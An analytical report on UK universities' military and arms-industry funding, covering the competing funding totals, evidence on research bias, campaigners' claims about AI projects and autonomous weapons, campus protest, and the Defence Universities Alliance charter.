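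Action on Armed Violence, a research charity, asked 76 universities about money they had received from 11 arms companies since 2013. The universities that answered reported a total of £190 million over eight years, according to Byline Times' *UK Universities Received At Least £190 Million from Major Arms Manufacturers* (2021). Seventeen refused to answer, including Bristol and Southampton, both large recipients in SGR's 2008 figures. Eleven said they had received nothing, but they could still have had MoD money because the charity asked only about companies.

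The newest and by far the largest total comes from the campaign group Demilitarise Education, which in February 2026 put the value of universities' arms-linked partnerships at £2,556,647,429 over eight years, according to The Canary's *In UK Students and Staff Oppose University Arms Trade Partnerships* (2026). That figure includes universities' investments in arms companies, which are not research income. In an earlier total of just over £1 billion, research partnerships made up £576 million, or roughly 55%, the group's co-founder wrote for Declassified UK. A governor who wants to know about research funding needs the research figure alone.

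| Compiler | Period | Universities | What it counted | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAT and Fellowship of Reconciliation | 2001–06 | 26 | Arms companies, military bodies, some research council money | £725m | £121m (£58m without the Cranfield contract) |
| SGR | Mostly 2005–06 | 13 | UK government bodies and seven companies | £23m | £23m |
| CAAT and Huffington Post | 2008–11 | 18 of 24 answered | UK military bodies and companies | £83m | £28m |
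| Action on Armed Violence | 2013–20 | 76 asked | 11 companies | £190m | £24m |
| Demilitarise Education | Eight years to 2026 | 90 | Research and academic partnerships, and investments | £2,557m | £320m |

The table cannot show whether military funding has grown, because the compilers counted different funders at different universities.

### A small share of a university, a large share of a department

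Universities often reply that military money is a small percentage of their income and so has little effect on their research. SGR answers that the money goes to a few departments. When the £83 million figure came out, Parkinson (2012), in *New Research on UK University-Military Links*, complained that the coverage had not made this clear. He wrote that military funding made up a large fraction of what the engineering departments received, and so had far more influence than the universities implied.

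British government bodies provided £23.6 million of the £83 million that the Huffington Post UK's *Arms Trade Firms Fund Elite Universities With £83m Over Three Years* attributed entirely to companies. CAAT's figure for companies is £62.8 million, but the two figures add up to £86.4 million, so one of CAAT's numbers must be wrong. Its percentages suggest that the companies gave about £59 million.

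A hypothetical university illustrates Parkinson's point. Its research income is £200 million, including £5 million of military money. All of the military money goes to the engineering department, which has a research income of £20 million.

| Military money | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| £5m | The university's £200m | 2.5% |
| £5m | The engineering department's £20m | 25% |

Both percentages are correct. The university could lose the £5 million without much trouble, but the department might have to cut jobs. The 25% is more useful to a student choosing an engineering PhD, and the share in the research group they would join is more useful still. Both percentages also depend on how military funding is defined. If £3 million of the £5 million came from Rolls-Royce for work on civil engines, military projects would make up only 10% of the department's income.

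Parkinson gave no departmental figures in his comment. The 2008 study has few because many universities refused to say which departments received the money. SGR found that about 11% of Cambridge's research income from British industry came from aerospace and military sources, compared with 0.75% from oil companies. That industry income totalled only £20.6 million, so the aerospace and military share of all Cambridge's research income would be far lower.

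### Whether the money changes research

SGR argues that a funder can bias research without interfering in it. It says staff who depend on military grants work on problems that interest the military, leaving fewer skilled people for civil projects. Parkinson adds that even small sums can create sympathy for the funder's view. These effects are plausible, but a department's income cannot show whether they occurred, because an engineer with military funding may have wanted to study jet engines before finding a sponsor.

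SGR's direct evidence comes mostly from interviews and correspondence. SGR approached 78 people at the 16 universities. About 40% of those without military funding responded, but only 20% of those with it. Several of the researchers without military funding worried that military and commercial money made research more conformist and less open, and that governments favoured high-technology answers to security problems over diplomacy and politics. Some said they felt unable to raise these concerns openly. At one university, two people objected to a master's course for a military funder's staff.

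Most respondents, however, with or without military funding, said that commercial sponsors let researchers get on with their work. One professor without military funding thought that military training courses brought prestige to the university and created no "ethical dilemmas". Many thought it acceptable to take military money even if the funder's aims were unlikely to be met, provided the money supported their own research. Academics may therefore also influence how military budgets are spent, by using them to pay for research that interests them.

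SGR sided with the critics, citing its other evidence, much of which was that people had declined to talk. None of the vice-chancellors it approached answered its questions. BAE ignored eleven requests, and QinetiQ did not reply either. SGR took this silence as a sign that military money brings secrecy. But the acting vice-chancellor of Plymouth, which received £214,000, was as silent as the vice-chancellor of Southampton, which received £2.65 million. Busy managers may simply not answer unsolicited questions from a campaign group.

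The evidence of restrictions on publishing is firmer. Staff at two Defence Technology Centres, where universities and companies worked together for the MoD, told SGR that they screened papers for military sensitivity. Rolls-Royce said that all partners reviewed publications to remove commercially sensitive information. SGR could not establish how many papers these checks changed or stopped.

It also suggested that military-funded work might go through less independent review. One researcher with funding from QinetiQ, General Dynamics and the MoD had given eleven conference presentations and published one journal article in three years. A colleague of similar seniority elsewhere, without such funding, had three presentations, four articles and a book chapter. A comparison of two people is very weak evidence, and SGR itself called the finding "impressionistic".

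Later work has not filled the gap. Ajonye (2024), in *Weaponising Universities*, a report for CAAT and Demilitarise Education, argues that military partnerships threaten departments' autonomy and that insecure jobs discourage staff from objecting. To support the second point, Ajonye cites a study in which tenured academics were far more likely than others to sign petitions against fossil fuel investments. Job insecurity could well discourage protests about weapons too, but the study did not test this. In 2026 Declassified UK found arms industry representatives on at least 53 advisory committees at 21 universities. Sam Perlo-Freeman of CAAT had little doubt that this had affected academic freedom, but added, "The question is exactly how. We need answers" (Consortium News, *UK Arms Industry’s Direct University Influence*, 2026).

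Researchers could test the influence of military money by following departments that won or lost a large military contract and comparing their research topics, publications and appointments with those of similar departments. None of these studies did this. They show that military money is widespread and concentrated in certain subjects, and that some contracts restrict publication, but they do not measure how far the money has moved research away from civil problems.

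Universities mostly defend the money on security grounds and deny being secretive. In 2008 Universities UK, which represents them, told Corbyn that universities had legitimate commercial and security reasons for withholding some information, and that the complaint about freedom of information was "unfounded". Its chief executive, Vivienne Stern, said in 2026 that universities have "an integral role in our national security", according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Boost for skills and research as 35 universities across the UK partner*. Parkinson replies that the companies paying for the research also export weapons, including to governments that violently suppressed protests in 2011, such as those of Libya, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. This is a good reason to question a project for an exporter, but a weaker objection to work that Dstl commissions for British forces.

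More openness would at least give both sides the same figures, but it would not end the disagreement. LERU's *Defence Research in European Universities*, a paper from a network of research universities that includes Oxford and Imperial, accepts that defence research raises genuine conflicts of values which better procedures alone cannot resolve. In 2008, SGR mainly recommended that every university publish all its funding each year, along with the papers and other results that came from it. Cambridge already published its funding sources, and SGR treated this as the minimum standard. SGR also asked the government to enforce the deadlines for freedom of information requests, and to move money from weapons technology to work on the causes of conflict. In 2025, the University of East Anglia still had no central record of who funded its research.

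## Judging AI research, campus recruitment and the Defence Universities Alliance

A funding total does not show what the research is for. In its journal, *Responsible Science*, SGR has published several articles on whether university AI and robotics projects could contribute to autonomous weapons. Their reasoning starts from the functions an autonomous drone needs, which *Lethal and autonomous* (Burt, 2019) set out for SGR. The drone must move, plan, gather intelligence, monitor its own condition and work with people or other machines. To use force, it must also detect, recognise and track a target, then fire. Most of these functions have civilian uses. For example, a drone that searches for lost walkers needs nearly all of them, though it does not need to fire.

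### One project at Edinburgh

The University of Edinburgh led a project called Signal Processing in the Information Age, worth nearly £4.1 million over six years. Signal processing extracts information from sensor data such as radar or sonar. In *Is the University of Edinburgh involved in research for autonomous weapons?*, Andrés Sánchez (2022) argues that the work can help develop lethal autonomous weapons.

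The project belonged to a four-university consortium that the MoD and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded explicitly to improve military capabilities. BAE Systems, Leonardo and Thales were project partners, and the MoD could call on a pool of signal-processing academics at short notice.

The link to autonomous weapons, however, is an inference. The project description mentions deep learning, a form of machine learning, and Andrés Sánchez concludes that the results could help drones detect, recognise and track targets. This is plausible, since the partners were companies with an interest in autonomous systems. But the same tracking software could help a ship's crew spot an incoming missile or a coastguard find a boat. A weapon becomes autonomous only when someone connects the tracking to the firing and removes the human decision in between, which may happen years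 later at another organisation. The article gives good evidence that the project served the military, but none that its results went into an autonomous weapon.

Andrés Sánchez says that Edinburgh had no comprehensive research ethics policy that dealt adequately with such weapons. In January 2021 the Student Council backed a narrower measure, a pledge from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. In March the university refused to sign, after its College of Science and Engineering objected that the research was dual-use. That would be a good reason to reject a ban on all military research, but it is a weaker reason to reject a pledge about one kind of weapon, unless the university feared that "support" would cover any component that someone else might later build into one.

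Other projects are closer to a weapon. Manthorpe Rizatepe (2021), a student campaigner writing for SGR, reports that Oxford's engineering department received £129,000 from Rolls-Royce for Tempest, a planned combat aircraft. The link to a weapon is strong because a combat aircraft has no civilian version, but the link to autonomy is weaker because Rolls-Royce's part in Tempest is the engine. Durham University belonged to an industry team that worked on a swarm of 20 drones for Dstl, a military customer. The drones were meant to coordinate themselves, although a swarm can carry cameras instead of weapons.

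### The campaign's list of 65 programmes

The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots looked for such links at 12 universities and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities*, describe how student fellows searched public information between July 2021 and March 2022 and interviewed researchers, university representatives and student bodies. They found 65 programmes whose results might be used in autonomous weapons or help their development, even indirectly. They rated the risk as follows.

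| Rating | Main criteria | Campaign's example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | The purpose is to contribute to weapons, targeting or tactics such as swarming, and the funder is an MoD agency or a contractor with a record in military autonomy | Better sensors, funded by a multinational arms company |
| Medium | Dual-use research in a field such as robotics, computing or sensors | Software for self-driving vehicles |
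| Lower | No obvious military or dual-use application in autonomous technology | Rules for future autonomous technology |
| Insufficient information | Too little public information to judge | A project with a one-sentence description |

Edwards (2023), summarising the findings for SGR, reports that 17 of the 65 received the higher rating. Those 17 deserve more attention than the full list, because any large robotics department probably has work that would be rated medium, as self-driving software is. Even the example given for the higher rating qualifies mostly because of its funder, since better sensors can serve many purposes. Griffiths and colleagues accept that they cannot infer that every project currently contributes directly to autonomous weapons. They also chose institutions with significant MoD funding and links to arms companies, so the results do not show how common such research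 is elsewhere.

Edwards is SGR's liaison to the campaign, and Andrés Sánchez wrote about Edinburgh while a junior fellow there. The articles therefore present the campaign's case without checking it independently.

The government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Griffiths and colleagues agree that none of the MoD's projects at the time was intended to produce a lethal autonomous weapon, but they worry that the MoD was funding parts that others could later combine into one. An assurance from today's MoD cannot rule that out, because it does not bind a later government or a company's foreign customers.

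In interviews, some researchers told the campaign that they had not known about the risks of dual-use work, and others felt they had to choose between their ethics and continuing a project. In October 2022 the campaign wrote to the heads of all 13 institutions to suggest safeguards. Few had replied by June 2023.

### Careers fairs, protest and divestment

Arms companies also recruit at universities. In *Disciplining dissent*, SGR's main article on the subject, Shewan (2025) argues that universities short of money depend on these companies for research income and graduate jobs, and have begun to treat protest against them as a security problem.

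Citing a *Guardian* report of 8 October 2025, Shewan writes that Glasgow, Loughborough and Heriot-Watt agreed to monitor student societies' social media for signs of protest against companies supplying the Israeli military. Cardiff moved a careers fair online at the request of BAE Systems. Shewan's word "agreed" suggests that the companies asked for the monitoring, but the *Guardian*'s headline was that universities had "offered" to monitor students, which suggests that they volunteered. Neither word establishes that staff monitored anyone.

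Shewan quotes no reply from the universities. They could reasonably argue that reading public posts before an event is ordinary security planning, which protects students as well as recruiters, but that would not justify passing information about students' politics to a company that might later consider them for a job. *How UK universities briefed BAE Systems on pro-Palestine campus protests* (Dominican Republic Post, September 2026) reported that 13 British universities had discussed the handling of protests with BAE. Each case should be judged on whether the university shared only the time of a demonstration or the names of the people planning it.

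Police arrested three students at a careers fair at the University of Leeds in October 2025. Shewan blames the arrests on the growing security presence on campuses but does not say what the students had done, so the arrests are weak evidence that universities punish dissent. Cambridge is a clearer case because it sought a five-year injunction against protests and, according to Shewan, obtained a year-long ban on pro-Palestine protests on parts of its campus.

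Protest has also changed policy. In May 2025 staff and students at King's College, Cambridge, voted in a referendum for the college to stop investing in arms companies. The college then committed to full divestment by the end of the year, withdrawing £2.2 million from companies such as Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems and Korea Aerospace. Shewan credits staff and student campaigners but names no group. The decision covers the college's investments, not the university's research or careers fairs. A shareholding is much easier to give up than a research contract, because no one's job or PhD depends on it.

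### What members of the Defence Universities Alliance agree to

The Defence Universities Alliance makes recruitment and research part of one agreement with the MoD. According to Times Higher Education's *Universities join new UK ‘defence alliance’ to boost research* (2026), the ministry first planned for up to 20 founding members but chose 35 from almost 100 applicants. The Henry Royce Institute's list of alliance members includes nine of the 13 institutions in the killer robots study, including Edinburgh and Oxford. Cambridge and Imperial, which received the most in SGR's 2008 figures, are not on the list, but they may still do military research, since non-members can work with the MoD.

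The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (2026) sets three aims: more military research, more graduates with the skills for military careers and an interest in them, and closer collaboration between government, universities and industry. Members must expand their military research, publicise it, meet security standards, and allow arms companies and the armed forces to attend careers events. In return, the MoD offers advice on what it needs, a chance to influence its plans, and better access to officials, ministers and companies.

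Membership brings no funding for now, but the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) mentions possible "exclusive, or advantaged" funding later. Universities that expressed willingness to join have already gained extra points in an Office for Students funding competition, according to Wonkhe's *The Defence Universities Alliance opens for business*. A university can leave without penalty, but leaving would become more expensive if some funding were reserved for members.

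The MoD says Britain faces "a new era of threat" and must involve the whole of society in its defence. The University of Oxford's *Oxford joins new Defence Universities Alliance* (2026) emphasises dual-use technology and research on subjects such as pandemics and cyber security. King's College London's *King's joins Defence Universities Alliance* (2026) adds peacebuilding and diplomacy. (King's College London has no connection with the Cambridge college that divested.)

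Most of the organised criticism comes from Demilitarise Education and its allies. In Demilitarise Education's *Defence Universities Alliance*, published in October 2026, the coalition argues that the alliance's members will move research away from social and environmental problems and funnel graduates into the arms industry. The table compares the coalition's claims, and one by University College London (UCL), with the alliance's charter.

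| Claim | What the charter requires | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Members will redirect research to military uses (Demilitarise Education) | "Actively growing" military research and capacity | Likely if the total research budget does not grow |
| Members must publicise the alliance (Demilitarise Education) | Publicity for members' own military research and the importance of supporting defence | Inaccurate in detail, but members must promote the cause |
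| Members will funnel students into arms jobs (Demilitarise Education) | Promotion of these careers within "a balanced portfolio of impartial careers guidance" | Overstated, although the alliance does want more graduates to consider them |
| The alliance pledges to respect academic freedom (Demilitarise Education, which doubts the pledge) | Resistance to foreign interference with academic freedom | Too generous to the charter |
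| UCL's application committed it to nothing new (UCL) | "Actively growing" military research and capacity | Hard to reconcile with signing the charter |

The critics' strongest evidence is the charter's statement that the MoD is working to ensure that funding from UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, "provides greater support to Defence aims and objectives". If the research budget stays the same, more money for military aims means less for other research. That could affect researchers at every university, including those that never joined the alliance.

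UCL replied in an email to students' union representatives that its application only "described our current activities and capabilities", as quoted in Musgrove's *UCL joins Defence Universities Alliance despite backlash* (2026). But the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Membership Application Guidance* (2026) told applicants that assessors would award marks for plans to expand military research and send more graduates into military careers. UCL's claim that membership will not override the ethical review of individual projects is better supported, since nothing in the charter requires a university to approve a particular project or an academic to work on one.

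The alliance's charter requires members to resist foreign attempts to undermine their autonomy or the academic freedom of staff, students and visiting speakers, but it does not mention pressure from the MoD or a British arms company. Oxford and Bristol have made their own promises to protect academic freedom, which are not terms of the alliance. The UK government had said that the alliance would encourage "ethical defence research". The word "ethical" does not appear in the charter, although members must follow the Concordat to Support Research Integrity, a national agreement that includes ethical standards.

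Some people who worry about the alliance do not oppose military research. In RUSI's *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?*, the doctoral student Meghan Udale accepts the case for closer cooperation but calls for clear governance and transparent ethical review. She also warns that large arms companies could capture the benefits of publicly funded research. Staff union branches at Cardiff and Swansea went further and passed motions against membership, according to *Staff push back against Welsh universities joining UK defence alliance* (Mansfield, 2026).

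Sandler Clarke (2026) notes in *Universities That Targeted Pro-Gaza Students Deepen Links to Arms Trade* that several universities that acted against pro-Palestine students and staff have joined the alliance. This overlap does not show that one led to the other, because the alliance includes many of Britain's largest universities, where many of the protests also took place.

SGR appears to have published no statement on the alliance. Its news page, which shows a selection of recent work, listed none in November 2026. SGR was also not among the ten organisations that endorsed Demilitarise Education's statement of May 2026, as reproduced in Stop the War Coalition's *Condemning the Defence Universities Alliance*. It does support Demilitarise Education's wider petition, *UK Universities*, which asks universities to end all financial, academic and research partnerships with the arms industry.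 The petition now opens with the alliance, but SGR endorsed the earlier version, so its support is not a statement about the charter.

### What to ask a university for

The proposals in the articles SGR has published are more modest than the petition's. Edwards recommends openness about the aims and funding of research, better ethical review and training for dual-use projects, and signing the Future of Life pledge. Manthorpe Rizatepe wants the government to support a treaty on autonomous weapons, and suggests that universities sign either a "civil clause", which is a promise to do only civilian research, or a contract in which the funder guarantees not to use the results in autonomous weapons. Twenty German universities have signed a civil clause since 1986.

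A university is more likely to accept a contractual guarantee than a civil clause, because a guarantee would have let the Edinburgh project continue, while a civil clause would have ruled it out. However, the guarantee would bind only the funder, and anyone else could still use the published results. The contract would also need to define an autonomous weapon, because the campaign's definition covers some systems already in service.

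Staff and students can begin with a freedom of information request. The University of East Anglia's *FOI_26-186 Application to Defence Universities Alliance* (2026) records one from August 2026, which asked whether the university had applied to join the alliance and, if so, for a copy of the form. The university replied within three weeks that it had not. The same request to a member could produce much more. Applicants had to complete a separate evidence template on their military research over the past three years, and the MoD also asked for funding totals for 2023–24 and 2024–25 and the number of PhDs with military funding. A member has therefore already gathered much of the information that universities often say is too expensive to find. The university may still withhold some of this information, since the MoD treats applications as commercially sensitive, but the requester can point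 out that the charter obliges members to publish and raise awareness of their military research.

A second request could cover the minutes recording the decision, any consultation with staff and students, and whether the university's senate or governing body voted. Demilitarise Education's coalition asks for open votes, which would at least show who was responsible for the decision.

An example of ethical review is more informative than a policy document. At Durham University, departments and faculties examine research before formal ethical consideration at university level. Staff at Durham or elsewhere could ask whether reviewers consider the funder and the likely use of the results, or only matters such as the consent of research participants. They could also ask whether reviewers have ever refused a military project or changed its contract. Someone about to join a project can ask for the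 terms on publication and for written confirmation that they may decline military work without harm to their position.

Requests for civilian alternatives also need to be specific. A doctoral student could ask for a supervisor and funding without a military partner before accepting a place, when changing topic is still easy. Students at a university in the alliance will find it hard to exclude arms companies from a careers fair, because the charter requires members to allow and support the companies' attendance. But the charter also promises balanced and impartial guidance, and students can use that promise to ask that the fair include civilian employers that need the same skills, such as hospitals, energy companies and climate research groups.
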